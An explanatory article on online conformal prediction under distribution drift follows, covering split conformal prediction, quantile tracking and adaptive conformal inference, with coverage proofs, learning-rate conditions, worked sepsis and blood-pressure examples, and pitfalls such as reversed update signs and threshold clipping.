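# Online conformal prediction under distribution drift, and its use for sepsis and other clinical risk scores

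## What is conformal prediction, and why does drift break it?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictive model's output into a set of possible outcomes. The user picks a rate in advance, say 90%, and the method builds sets that contain the true outcome at that rate. It works with any model, though a bad model produces large sets. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik described an early form of it in 1998. Much of the current interest comes from machine learning, where models are often too complicated for anyone to work out their error rates directly.

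Conformal prediction requires past and future data to be alike in a precisely defined sense. Hospital data often don't meet this requirement, because patient populations, laboratory equipment, admission policies and treatments change. Statisticians call such change distribution drift, and it can make the prediction sets miss the true outcome far more often than the user intended. Online conformal prediction handles data that arrive one after another and adjusts its sets as outcomes come in. One candidate use is the early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, for which computer models already score patients hour by hour.

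### Building a prediction set from 19 scores

Conformal prediction uses a nonconformity score, a number that is large when a candidate outcome disagrees with the model's prediction. For a numerical outcome, the simplest score is the absolute difference between the candidate and the prediction. If a model predicts that a patient's systolic blood pressure will be 110 mmHg in one hour, a candidate outcome of 115 has a score of 5 and a candidate of 150 has a score of 40.

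*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes several versions of the method. Split conformal prediction is the most widely used because it requires fitting the model only once. It uses one batch of data to fit the model and a separate batch, the calibration set, to measure how wrong the model tends to be. With n calibration patients and a target error rate α, the procedure is as follows.

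1. Compute the nonconformity score of each calibration patient, using the outcome that really occurred.
2. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. This value is the threshold.
3. For a new patient, put into the prediction set every outcome whose score is at or below the threshold.

Here is a case small enough to do by hand, with invented numbers. Nineteen calibration patients have these errors in mmHg, already sorted:

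1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 16, 18, 21, 24, 30

With α = 0.1, k is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 24. The prediction set for a new patient with a prediction of 110 is therefore 86 to 134.

The n + 1 in the formula matters in small samples. With 20 calibration scores, using n instead would put the cutoff at the 18th smallest score, and the sets would cover only 18/21 of new outcomes, or 86%. Using n + 1 puts the cutoff at the 19th, which raises coverage to 19/21, or 90.5%. With eight scores or fewer, k equals n + 1, so there is no kth score to use as a cutoff, and the set must contain every possible outcome to guarantee 90% coverage.

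The same method works for yes-or-no outcomes. A common nonconformity score is one minus the model's probability for the candidate answer. If a sepsis model gives a patient a risk score of 0.3, the answer "sepsis" has a nonconformity score of 0.7 and "no sepsis" has 0.3. With a threshold of 0.6, the prediction set contains only "no sepsis". Unlike the risk score, which is higher for patients in more danger, the nonconformity score measures how badly a candidate answer fits the model's prediction.

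### Why the sets cover 90% of outcomes

The guarantee assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, and draws without replacement from a finite list are too, even though they are not independent.

Suppose the 19 calibration scores and the score of the new patient's true outcome are exchangeable, and no two are equal. Then the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to 20 (largest) among them. If its rank is 1 to 18, at most 17 calibration scores lie below it, so it is smaller than the 18th smallest calibration score and the prediction set contains the outcome. If its rank is 19 or 20, at least 18 calibration scores lie below it and the set misses the outcome. Coverage is therefore 18/20, or exactly 90%.

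For general n, the same count gives coverage of k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by no more than 1/(n + 1). Ties between scores can only increase coverage. The method is so widely applicable because this argument holds regardless of the model's quality or the distribution's shape.

The coverage this argument guarantees, however, is an average over two things, the first of which is the calibration set. A hospital calibrates once and then keeps the resulting threshold, so its own coverage may be above or below that average. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for independent data without ties, coverage varies between calibration sets according to a Beta distribution with mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2). With a 90% target and 19 calibration scores, the standard deviation is about 6.5 percentage points, and about one calibration set in twelve yields true coverage below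 80%. With 1,000 scores, the standard deviation drops to about one point.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over patients. A ward could have 95% coverage for nine tenths of its patients and 45% for the remaining tenth, and the overall figure would still be 90%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews results showing that no method can guarantee 90% coverage given each individual patient's features without assumptions about the distribution. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026), a study of radiotherapy planning, has the same limitation, since its guarantee is an average over calibration and test data.

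### How a sepsis early-warning model works

*The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) explains sepsis in lay terms as a life-threatening illness in which the body, while reacting to an infection, damages its own organs and tissues. There is no gold-standard test for it, so the Sepsis-3 task force gave criteria that hospital staff, or a computer reading the records, can apply. The patient must have a suspected infection and a rise of at least 2 points in the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 using measurements such as platelet count and blood pressure. A patient whose creatinine, a marker of kidney function, climbs from 1.0 to 2.1 mg/dL gains 2 points from that alone. Singer and colleagues associate a SOFA rise of at least 2 points with hospital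 mortality above 10%.

A model also needs an onset time to predict, which requires further rules. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe a typical set for their model COMPOSER. They infer suspicion of infection when clinicians order a blood culture followed by intravenous antibiotics within 72 hours, or antibiotics followed by a culture within 24 hours, with the antibiotics continuing for at least three days. The organ dysfunction must fall between 48 hours before and 24 hours after the suspicion, and the time of suspicion counts as the onset. Because the label depends partly on what clinicians do, a hospital's recorded sepsis changes when it changes how it orders cultures, even if its patients are just as ill.

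COMPOSER works through each stay in prediction windows of one hour. In every window it takes in 40 clinical variables, among them heart rate, temperature, white cell count and lactate, and carries the last known value forward where there is no new one. Its output is a risk score between 0 and 1. When the risk score crosses the alarm threshold, which Shashikumar and colleagues set at 0.561 for intensive care and 0.414 for emergency departments, the system fires an alarm and then stays silent for six hours. An alarm counts as correct if sepsis begins 4 to 48 hours later. (COMPOSER also has a conformal component that screens out unfamiliar patients, but the rest of this pipeline does not depend on it.)

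Four measures describe how well such a model does:

- Sensitivity is the share of septic cases that the model flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of non-septic cases that it flags. Specificity is one minus this rate.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly septic.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

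Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common sepsis is. Suppose 40 of 1,000 hourly windows are septic, and a model has 80% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate. It flags 32 septic windows and 96 others, so 32 of 128 flags, or 25%, are right. If 30 windows are septic instead, the same model's positive predictive value drops to about 20%. Shashikumar and colleagues expected these rates in intensive care, and their results were similar or better. In the intensive care units of their second hospital, COMPOSER had a positive predictive value of 24.3% and an AUROC of 0.925, computed with the silencing rule in force, so AUROC alone is a poor guide to how many alarms a nurse will find worth answering.

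### What drifts in a hospital

A patient record has inputs (the measurements) and an outcome (sepsis or not, or next hour's blood pressure). Drift can occur in three places.

Input drift is a change in the mix of measurements while the probability of the outcome, given the measurements, stays the same. COMPOSER's inputs include the time since each variable was last measured, so if a hospital starts drawing blood less often, the model receives more stale values even if the patients are the same. Shashikumar and colleagues list differences in missing data, caused by hospital workflow, among the main reasons sepsis models do worse at new sites.

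Drift in the outcome rate means that sepsis becomes more or less common, while septic and non-septic patients each look the same as before. In the emergency department data from the first of COMPOSER's two hospitals, 4.7% of hourly windows were septic in the test set from 2016 to 2019, and 5.5% in a later set from August 2019 to February 2020. Some of that rise may be seasonal, since the later set leaves out the spring and early summer. When sepsis is rarer, a patient with the same measurements, such as fever and heart rate, is less likely to have it.

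The relation between inputs and outcome can also change directly, so that the same measurements lead to a different outcome or label. For example, *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (2025) revises SOFA for the first time in 30 years, using data from 3.34 million patient encounters. The new version keeps the six organ systems but introduces new variables and cut-offs. If a hospital switched its sepsis label from the old score to the new one, two patients with identical measurements could get different labels depending on the date. Hospitals may not all switch. The 2024 edition of *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* uses the Sepsis-3 criteria with a SOFA rise of 2 points.

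The three kinds of drift tend to occur together. Coverage depends on the data only through the nonconformity scores, so how drift changes those scores matters more than which kind of drift it is. For example, an influx of older patients does not reduce coverage if the model's errors on them follow the same distribution as before.

### What happens to a fixed threshold

Suppose the hospital changes how it treats low blood pressure, and the blood pressure model's errors grow. The table shows the old threshold of 24 mmHg applied to 19 new patients whose errors are the original ones, scaled up.

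| Change in the scores | Outcomes covered, of 19 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 95% |
| A quarter larger | 16 | 84% |
| Half as large again | 15 | 79% |
| Doubled | 12 | 63% |

The first row shows 95%, not the 90% expected for new patients, because the threshold came from those same scores. When the errors double, the number of misses among the 19 outcomes rises from one to seven. The rank argument fails at its first step because a new score is now more likely to land near the top of the list than near the bottom. To restore coverage, the threshold would have to rise to 48, and the patient with a prediction of 110 would get a set from 62 to 158. A set that wide is not much use at the bedside, but it accurately reflects how uncertain the predictions have become. If the errors halved instead, the old threshold would cover all 19 outcomes, but with sets much wider than they need to be.

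Adding each new score to the calibration set helps when the drift is slow or happens once, but it doesn't guarantee long-run coverage. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyse split conformal prediction with every past score included and note that it can still miss the long-run target on some sequences. In the extreme case where every score is larger than all the scores before it, the method at α = 0.1 misses every outcome from the tenth onward, and its long-run coverage falls towards zero.

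Coverage can also fail on real data. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) predicted the volatility of share prices, recalibrating each day on the latest 1,250 trading days with a fixed target of 90%. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, coverage fell well below the target during the 2008 financial crisis, because the five years of calibration data came mostly from calmer periods. The paper shows four of the twelve stocks examined, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, so the example shows that such failures happen but not how often.

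If only the inputs have drifted, giving more weight to the calibration patients who resemble the new ones corrects for the drift exactly. Gibbs and Candès point out that this requires the relation between inputs and outcome to have stayed constant, and an accurate estimate of how much more common each kind of patient has become. A hospital seldom knows either. Quantile tracking, the online method, needs neither because it moves the threshold up or down after each outcome, depending on whether the last prediction set missed it.

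## How does quantile tracking move the threshold, and why does the error rate settle at the target?

Quantile tracking begins with any reasonable threshold, q_1, and corrects it after every outcome. At step t the model makes its prediction, and the prediction set contains every outcome whose nonconformity score is at or below the current threshold q_t. Then the true outcome arrives. Let err_t be 1 if the set missed it and 0 if the set contained it. The next threshold is

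q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α)

where α is the target error rate and η, the learning rate, is a positive number that sets the size of the corrections. Some versions change the learning rate as they go, but the basic method keeps it constant.

With a target error rate of α = 0.1 and a step size of η = 0.05, a miss raises the threshold by 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, and a covered outcome lowers it by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. So nine covered outcomes undo one miss. If more than one outcome in ten is a miss, the threshold rises and the prediction sets grow. If fewer are, the threshold falls and the sets shrink.

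The table shows a sepsis model over five steps, with invented scores. As before, the nonconformity score is one minus the model's probability for the true answer.

| Step | Threshold before | Score of the true outcome | Result | Threshold after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.30 | covered | 0.595 |
| 2 | 0.595 | 0.70 | missed | 0.640 |
| 3 | 0.640 | 0.20 | covered | 0.635 |
| 4 | 0.635 | 0.99 | missed | 0.680 |
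| 5 | 0.680 | 0.05 | covered | 0.675 |

The misses at steps 2 and 4 raise the threshold by the same amount, although the score exceeded it by 0.105 in one case and 0.355 in the other, because the update depends only on whether a miss occurred. A mistyped laboratory value therefore can't move the threshold far, but the threshold takes many steps to adjust to a large and lasting jump in the model's errors.

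The blood pressure model whose errors doubled shows roughly how many outcomes this takes. Its old threshold of 24 mmHg covered 12 of 19 outcomes, and the right threshold was 48. Suppose each new prediction error is equally likely to be any of the 19 doubled ones, and let η be 1 mmHg, so that a miss adds 0.9 and a covered outcome subtracts 0.1. At a threshold of 24, the chance of a miss is 7/19, or 37%, and the threshold rises by 0.27 mmHg per step on average. At 36, the chance is 3/19 and the average rise is 0.06. If the threshold rose by exactly the average amount at each step, it would reach 36 after about 77 outcomes and 42 after about 181. By then the error rate is 2/19, or 10.5%, which is so close to the 10% target that the threshold barely rises.

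### Where the update comes from

The update is gradient descent on a standard loss function. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) derive it this way in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* and name the method quantile tracking.

The loss in question is the quantile loss, also known as the pinball loss. For a threshold q and a score s, it equals

- (1 − α)(s − q) if the score is above the threshold,
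- α(q − s) if the score is at or below it.

With α = 0.1, a threshold that is 10 mmHg too low has a loss of 9, and one that is 10 mmHg too high has a loss of only 1, so the best threshold lies towards the high end of the scores. The three largest of the 19 original calibration errors were 21, 24 and 30. A threshold between 21 and 24 has 17 scores below it and two above. Raising it by 1 mmHg adds 17 × 0.1 = 1.7 to the total loss and removes 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, so the total falls by 0.1. Between 24 and 30, raising it by 1 mmHg adds 1.8 and removes only 0.9, so the total rises. The total loss is therefore smallest at exactly 24, the threshold that split conformal prediction picked from the same scores.

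The same thing holds for a whole distribution of scores. If the threshold q covers a share F(q) of outcomes, the slope of the expected loss at q is

αF(q) − (1 − α)(1 − F(q)) = F(q) − (1 − α)

which is the coverage minus the target coverage. It is zero when the two agree, so minimising the expected loss and hitting the target coverage are the same problem.

Gradient descent minimises a loss by stepping repeatedly against its slope. The online version doesn't wait to collect all the scores and uses the loss of the latest one alone. That loss has slope −(1 − α) in q after a miss and slope α after a covered outcome. Multiplying by −η gives a step of +η(1 − α) or −ηα, which is the update above. (At s = q the loss has a kink, and any slope between the two values is legitimate. Counting a tie as covered settles the matter.)

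### Why the error rate settles at the target

None of this yet proves anything about coverage under drift, because a drifting distribution has no single best threshold to descend to. The proof takes a different and shorter route. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, give it for scores between 0 and some maximum B, with a starting threshold in the same range. For a constant learning rate, their result is that after T outcomes the share of misses differs from α by at most

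(B + η) / (ηT)

The first step is to show that the threshold stays within a range of width B + η. Every score lies between 0 and B. When the threshold is at B or higher, the set must contain the next outcome, so the threshold falls. It can therefore rise only from below B, and each rise adds η(1 − α), so it never exceeds B + η(1 − α). When the threshold is below 0, the next outcome must be a miss, so the threshold rises. It can therefore fall only from 0 or higher, and each fall subtracts ηα, so it never drops below −ηα.

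The second step is to add up the updates. Each one is the difference between two successive thresholds, so in the sum all the intermediate thresholds cancel, and only the last and the first remain:

q_{T+1} − q_1 = η × (number of misses − αT)

Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. Dividing both sides by ηT gives

share of misses − α = (q_{T+1} − q_1) / (ηT)

The numerator can't exceed B + η in size, by the first step, while the denominator grows with every outcome. That completes the proof.

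For the sepsis scores, B is 1. With η = 0.05, the bound is 1.05/(0.05 × T), or 21/T, which is 0.21 after 100 outcomes and 0.021 after 1,000. At a 10% target, the error rate must therefore lie between 0% and 31% after 100 outcomes, and between 7.9% and 12.1% after 1,000. A four-day stay produces about 100 hourly prediction windows, so the guarantee is too loose to be of much use if the tracker restarts with each patient. A tracker that runs continuously across all patients on a busy ward soon passes 1,000 windows.

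Bad luck can nearly reach the bound. If the threshold starts at 0 and every score is 1, the first 23 outcomes are all misses, because 22 rises of 0.045 only bring the threshold to 0.99. That is 20.7 more misses than the target of 2.3, and the bound allows an excess of 21.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the size of η relative to B. A blood pressure model, for example, might have errors of up to 200 mmHg. With η = 1 mmHg, the permitted excess is 201 misses, so the error rate is guaranteed to be within two percentage points of the target only after about 10,000 outcomes. The user doesn't need to know B to run the method, because the update doesn't use it.

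### A guarantee without probability

The proof does not require exchangeability, independence, slow drift or a good model. Its two steps would still hold if an opponent could see the current threshold and choose each outcome to do the most damage. They also hold if the hospital retrains its model every night, as long as the scores stay within the same range. The guarantee follows from arithmetic for any sequence that occurs, whereas the guarantee in split conformal prediction is a probability that depends on the data being exchangeable.

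The guarantee applies only to long-run coverage, the average over all the steps so far. A method that ignored the patients and gave a set containing every outcome nine times out of ten, and an empty set the tenth time, would meet a 90% target in the long run. Quantile tracking does respond to the data, but the proof doesn't use that fact, so it can't rule out a week of low coverage that is offset by higher coverage in later weeks.

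Gui and colleagues state the bound in terms of the number of misses, which never differs from αT by more than (B + η)/η, however long the sequence. With the numbers above, that is 21 misses. If the data were stable and the threshold were fixed at the right value, the misses would be independent, and their number over 10,000 outcomes would have a standard deviation of 30. Quantile tracking thus holds the count closer to the target than a perfect fixed threshold would. It can only do this by moving the threshold away from its best value after runs of good or bad luck, which is a disadvantage when the data are stable.

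The telescoping identity also gives the past error rate from the change in the threshold, without looking up individual outcomes. Suppose a sepsis tracker with η = 0.05 and α = 0.1 has moved its threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 over 400 outcomes. Dividing the change of 0.10 by η gives two misses above the target of 40, so the error rate was 42/400 = 10.5%. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) applies the identity to a related method in which some outcomes never become known. There it gives the exact deviation from the target over the steps with known outcomes, but extending the result to the other steps requires a further assumption.

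The guarantee holds for bounded scores, but it does not require them. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) shows more generally that, in gradient descent with a constant step size, the average gradient tends to zero if and only if the updated quantity grows more slowly than the number of steps. For quantile tracking the gradient is α − err_t, so the error rate settles at α if and only if q_T/T tends to zero, even if the threshold q_T grows without bound.

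Scores that grow steadily without limit can defeat the method. With η = 0.05 the threshold can rise by at most 0.045 per step. If the scores start above it and rise by 0.05 per step, every outcome is a miss, and the threshold grows in proportion to T while never catching up. This can't happen with sepsis scores, which are at most 1. It can happen for a while with a numerical outcome, if the learning rate is small compared with the pace of the drift. (Conformal PID control, an extension of quantile tracking, removes the need for bounded scores.)

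### Adaptive conformal inference

The idea of correcting coverage by feedback came before quantile tracking. Gibbs and Candès introduced it in 2021 as adaptive conformal inference, or ACI. Their method keeps a collection of past scores, as split conformal prediction does, and adjusts which quantile of them serves as the threshold. It has a nominal error level α_t, which usually starts at α, and the threshold at step t is the (1 − α_t)-quantile of the collected scores. After each outcome the level changes to

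α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where γ is the learning rate. The sign looks reversed, but it isn't, because a lower error level means a higher threshold. With γ = 0.005 and a 10% target, a miss lowers the level from 0.1 to 0.0955, so the next set uses the 90.45% quantile where the last one used the 90% quantile.

Gibbs and Candès also tried replacing err_t with a weighted average of recent misses that gives newer outcomes more weight. The level then moved more smoothly, but the results were almost the same, so they kept the simpler form.

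The proof has the same two steps. When the level falls below 0, the method outputs a set containing every outcome, so a miss is impossible and the level must rise. When it goes above 1 the set is empty, so a miss is certain and the level must fall. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and the sum of the updates telescopes. The share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT)

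With α_1 = 0.1 and γ = 0.005 this is 181/T, or 18 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes and 3.6 after 5,000.

ACI is a special case of quantile tracking. Angelopoulos and colleagues show this in the PID paper by replacing each score with its relative rank among the past scores and treating 1 − α_t as the threshold. Because relative ranks always lie between 0 and 1, the guarantee for ACI holds for scores of any size, whereas tracking the threshold directly requires bounded scores.

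The drawback is that ACI can produce infinite prediction sets. With a 10% target and a large learning rate of γ = 0.1, two misses in a row lower the level from 0.1 to −0.08. Each covered outcome then raises it by only 0.01, so the next eight sets all contain every possible outcome. Tracking the threshold directly would make the interval only somewhat wider after the same two misses.

The PID paper compares the two methods on forecasts of Amazon's daily opening share price, with a 90% target. The table below shows results for two of its four forecasting models, each with the default learning rates and with larger ones. The first number in each cell is for ACI and the second is for quantile tracking.

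| Forecasting model and learning rate | Coverage | Longest run of misses | Median set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, default | 89.4% / 89.4% | 6 / 3 | 13.4 / 13.3 |
| Transformer, default | 90.6% / 88.7% | 21 / 9 | 61.9 / 44.3 |
| Autoregressive, larger | 90.0% / 89.8% | 2 / 2 | infinite / 18.6 |
| Transformer, larger | 90.2% / 89.7% | 7 / 3 | 46.0 / 35.5 |

With the larger rate and the autoregressive model, which predicts each price from the previous three, more than half of ACI's sets were infinite. Quantile tracking reached nearly the same coverage with finite sets. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the two learning rates are on different scales with no obvious way to match them, and in the second row quantile tracking has smaller sets partly because it covered less. The paper sets the tracker's learning rate to a fraction of the largest recent score, so the rate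 varies and the simple proof doesn't apply directly. A more general theorem in the paper covers this case.

For sepsis, the advantage mostly disappears. The only possible answers are "sepsis" and "no sepsis", and a threshold of 1 or more puts both in the prediction set. That set is as uninformative as an infinite interval, and either method can produce it.

Gui and colleagues also use "ACI" for the threshold update, though they note that the original version updates the nominal level. A reader who sees the term therefore has to check whether the paper updates the threshold or the nominal level.

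### How ACI did on share prices and election results

The main experiment of Gibbs and Candès is the one on share price volatility in which a fixed 90% target failed for Fannie Mae in 2008. They predicted the square of each day's return with GARCH(1,1), a standard volatility model, and used the model's error divided by its prediction as the nonconformity score. They ran ACI with γ = 0.005 beside the fixed version and measured coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days, about two years.

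For comparison, Gibbs and Candès simulated independent misses with a probability of exactly 10%, because coverage fluctuates around 90% even then. On the four stocks shown in the main text (Nvidia, AMD, BlackBerry and Fannie Mae), ACI's coverage stayed within the range of these fluctuations throughout, including in 2008. They report that ACI also did well on the other eight stocks they examined.

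This is much better than the theorem guarantees. At this learning rate, the telescoping argument alone only limits the deviation over 500 days to 40 percentage points, because the level could move from one end of its range to the other. The good result must be largely due to the data, particularly the slow change in the distribution of scores.

A second run of the same experiment supports that reading. Gibbs and Candès used the plain error as the score, without dividing by the prediction. Volatile periods then produced much larger scores than calm ones, and ACI's coverage swung far more widely around 90%. A larger learning rate only partly helped. The long-run guarantee is the same for both scores, so it can't be used to choose between them. For a clinical model, the choice of score may therefore matter as much as the online update. One option is to scale errors by how uncertain the model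 is about each patient.

In their other test, they predicted Joe Biden's vote count in about 3,000 counties in the 2020 US presidential election. They ordered the counties by time zone, from east to west, to imitate the order in which results come in. Coverage with a fixed level dropped sharply each time the sequence crossed into a new time zone, while ACI kept it near 90% throughout. The order within each time zone was random, so a real election night, when rural counties tend to report before urban ones, would have had more drift.

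### Reversing the sign

The proof fails if, for example, the update has the wrong sign, so that a miss lowers the threshold and a covered outcome raises it.

Bhattacharya, Roy and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Bayesian Reflex*, a survey of online learning, print the update this way in their passage on sepsis prediction. Their formula adds to q_t the quantity

γ_t(1(s_{t+1} ≤ q_t) − (1 − α))

in which 1(s_{t+1} ≤ q_t) equals 1 if the set covers the outcome and 0 if it misses. With α = 0.1, a covered outcome raises the threshold by 0.1γ_t and a miss lowers it by 0.9γ_t. Swapping the two terms inside the outer brackets gives the correct update. The survey credits the formula to Zhou, Beyah and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsyn-OLCP*, whose sepsis system calculates its prediction intervals with an adaptation of EnbPI, another conformal method for time series.

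Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the right threshold for 90% coverage is 0.9. The learning rate is still 0.05, and the threshold starts at 0.6. Coverage is then only 60%, so the correct update would raise the threshold by 0.015 per step on average. The reversed update lowers it by the same amount, which makes misses more common and the next average step down larger. If every step equals its average, the threshold drops below 0 after about 23 steps. From then on, every set is empty and every outcome is a miss, which lowers the threshold further.

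If the threshold starts at 0.95 instead, it passes 1 after about 15 steps and keeps rising. Every prediction set then contains both "sepsis" and "no sepsis", and coverage is 100%. This failure is harder to notice because a monitoring report that showed only coverage would look excellent.

In the proof, the sum of the updates still telescopes, but the threshold no longer stays bounded. The method climbs the loss function when it should descend, so any small move away from the correct quantile grows.

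The mistake is easy to make because correct formulas differ in their signs. ACI lowers its level after a miss, while quantile tracking raises its threshold. Some authors record misses and others record covered outcomes. The sign in the gradient form also varies. The PID paper has a plus sign before the gradient, which is taken with respect to s − q, while Angelopoulos and colleagues' paper on decaying step sizes has a minus sign because the gradient is taken with respect to q. The safest check is to give the program a single miss and see whether the next prediction set gets larger.

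### Clipping the threshold

The other way to break the proof is to cap the threshold at 1 after each update. A programmer might well do this because sepsis scores never exceed 1, so a threshold of 1.04 gives the same prediction set as a threshold of 1.

Suppose the threshold starts at 1, with α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, and the scores alternate between 0.5 and 0.999. The prediction set covers the first outcome, which scores 0.5, so the threshold drops to 0.995. The next score, 0.999, is above the threshold, so that outcome is a miss. The update would raise the threshold to 1.04, but the cap limits it to 1. This cycle repeats indefinitely, so half of all outcomes are misses, although the target is 10%.

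Without the cap, the first miss raises the threshold to 1.04. Nine covered outcomes, four of them with a score of 0.999, then bring it back down to 0.995. The tenth outcome is the next miss, so the error rate is exactly 10%.

The part of the threshold above 1 doesn't affect the current set, but it determines how many outcomes the method will cover before it can miss again. Each time the cap applies, it removes 0.04 of this excess. The threshold stays within its range, so the first step of the proof still holds, but the updates no longer add up to the difference between the last threshold and the first.

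It is easy to make the same mistake with ACI by clipping its sets to keep them finite. The PID paper tests a version that limits each set to the largest score seen so far, which according to the paper has no guarantee of validity. On the Amazon data with the larger learning rate, clipping lowered ACI's coverage from 90.2% to 88.4% for the transformer model and from 90.0% to 89.8% for the autoregressive model. The clipped sets were finite but still larger on average than those of quantile tracking.

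Zinflou (2026) keeps the level between 0.001 and 0.999 in *SPLICE*, a system that fills long gaps in electricity records, but still states the limit that holds for the unclipped method. At a level of 0.001, the threshold is the 99.9% quantile of the past scores, which is finite. A run of unusually large errors could therefore exceed it repeatedly, and the level could not fall any further. This does not seem to have happened in Zinflou's tests, where coverage was 93% to 95% at a target of 95%, while a fixed calibration fell short by up to 7.5 points.

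The program can cap the threshold without losing the guarantee if it stores the uncapped value, uses that value for every update, and caps only the copy that it displays or uses to build the set. When scores can't exceed 1, the capped copy gives exactly the same sets, so the proof still holds. With ACI, the stored level must also be allowed to go below 0, and the method must output the full set when it does.

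## What must the learning rate satisfy?

The long-run guarantee holds for every constant learning rate, so it doesn't help in choosing one. Even a rate of 100 satisfies it for sepsis scores, although about nine in ten prediction sets would contain both answers and the rest would be empty. Choosing a sensible rate requires a further condition on how the method behaves when there is no drift.

In their paper on decaying step sizes, Angelopoulos and colleagues ask for two properties:

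- Long-run coverage: on any sequence of outcomes, the share of misses approaches α.
- Convergence: when the outcomes are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the threshold approaches the value that covers exactly 1 − α of them.

Instantaneous coverage is the probability that the current threshold covers the next outcome. Without convergence, it can swing between 80% and 100%. Long-run coverage can then be exactly 90% even though no single set has the reliability the user asked for.

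### Long-run coverage when the rate changes

With a constant rate, the threshold works as a counter of misses, which is what makes the telescoping proof so short. With a changing rate it doesn't, because a miss at a rate of 0.1 moves the threshold ten times as far as a miss at 0.01. Angelopoulos and colleagues repair the proof by dividing each update by its own rate:

err_t − α = (q_{t+1} − q_t) / η_t

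They then write 1/η_t as a sum of increments, with Δ_1 = 1/η_1 and Δ_t = 1/η_t − 1/η_{t−1} for every later step. Adding up the updates and grouping the terms by increment gives

number of misses − αT = Δ_1(q_{T+1} − q_1) + Δ_2(q_{T+1} − q_2) + … + Δ_T(q_{T+1} − q_T)

For scores between 0 and B, the threshold stays within a range of width B plus the largest rate used so far, so no bracket can exceed that width. For any positive rates whatever, the share of misses therefore differs from α by at most

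(B + largest rate) × (|Δ_1| + |Δ_2| + … + |Δ_T|) / T

If the rate never increases, no increment is negative, and they add up to 1/η_T. The bound becomes

(B + η_1) / (η_T T)

The bound tends to zero if η_T T grows without limit, so the learning rate may shrink, but only more slowly than 1/T. A rate of t^(−0.6) meets this condition. For sepsis scores, where B is 1, it gives a bound of 2/T^0.4, which is 13 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes, 5 after 10,000 and 0.8 after a million. A rate of 1/t shrinks too fast, and the bound for these scores is 2 at every T, which is uninformative because two shares can't differ by more than 1.

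### Convergence on stable data

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove convergence under two conditions on the rates, which statisticians name after Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, who introduced them in 1951:

- the rates η_1 + η_2 + … add up to infinity;
- their squares η_1² + η_2² + … add up to a finite number.

If the learning rates had a finite sum, the threshold could stop short of the value it needs to reach. For example, the rates 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on add up to 0.2, so a threshold that starts at 0.3 can never reach 0.9.

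The condition on the squares limits how much the threshold moves by chance. Each update has an average part, which pulls the threshold towards the right value, and a random part, which depends on whether this particular outcome was a miss. The random part has a variance of at most η_t²/4, and these variances add up. If the sum of η_t² is finite, the total variance is too, and the remaining random movement shrinks towards zero.

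The proof then rules out the two ways the threshold could fail to settle. First, it could stay below the right value by at least some fixed margin forever. Coverage would then always be too low, so the average update would be upward by at least a fixed multiple of η_t. Because the rates sum to infinity, the threshold would rise without limit, so it could not stay below the right value. Second, it could repeatedly approach the right value and move away again. Random fluctuations would then have to outweigh the average update, and late in the sequence too little random movement remains for that. The same reasoning applies above the right value.

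The theorem requires bounded scores and exactly one threshold that gives the right coverage. For coverage to converge, the scores must also have a continuous distribution. The model may retrain as data arrive if the distribution of its scores converges.

Convergence is slow. With a learning rate of t^(−0.6), the paper's bound on the threshold's typical distance from the right value shrinks like t^(−0.3), provided the scores are not too sparse around that value. Making the bound ten times smaller takes about 2,000 times as many outcomes.

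### Which rates have both properties

| Learning rate | Long-run bound tends to zero | Robbins–Monro conditions hold |
|---|---|---|
| constant | yes | no, the squares add up to infinity |
| t^(−0.4) | yes | no, the squares add up to infinity |
| t^(−0.6) | yes | yes |
| 1/t | no | yes |

Rates of the form t^(−a) pass both tests when a lies strictly between 1/2 and 1. The lower limit is less strict than the table suggests. The Robbins–Monro conditions are enough for convergence, but a result by Gui and colleagues implies that the average error in instantaneous coverage tends to zero for any a between 0 and 1. This result requires the scores to have a density that is neither zero nor infinite anywhere in their range.

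A constant learning rate does worse. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that on independent data with a fixed model, if α is a ratio of whole numbers such as 1/10, instantaneous coverage is exactly 0 infinitely often and exactly 1 infinitely often. If the model keeps retraining, coverage still comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often. This happens because every possible run of covered and missed outcomes eventually occurs in an endless sequence. With η = 0.05, 23 misses in a row raise the threshold from the bottom of its range to 1, where every outcome is covered.

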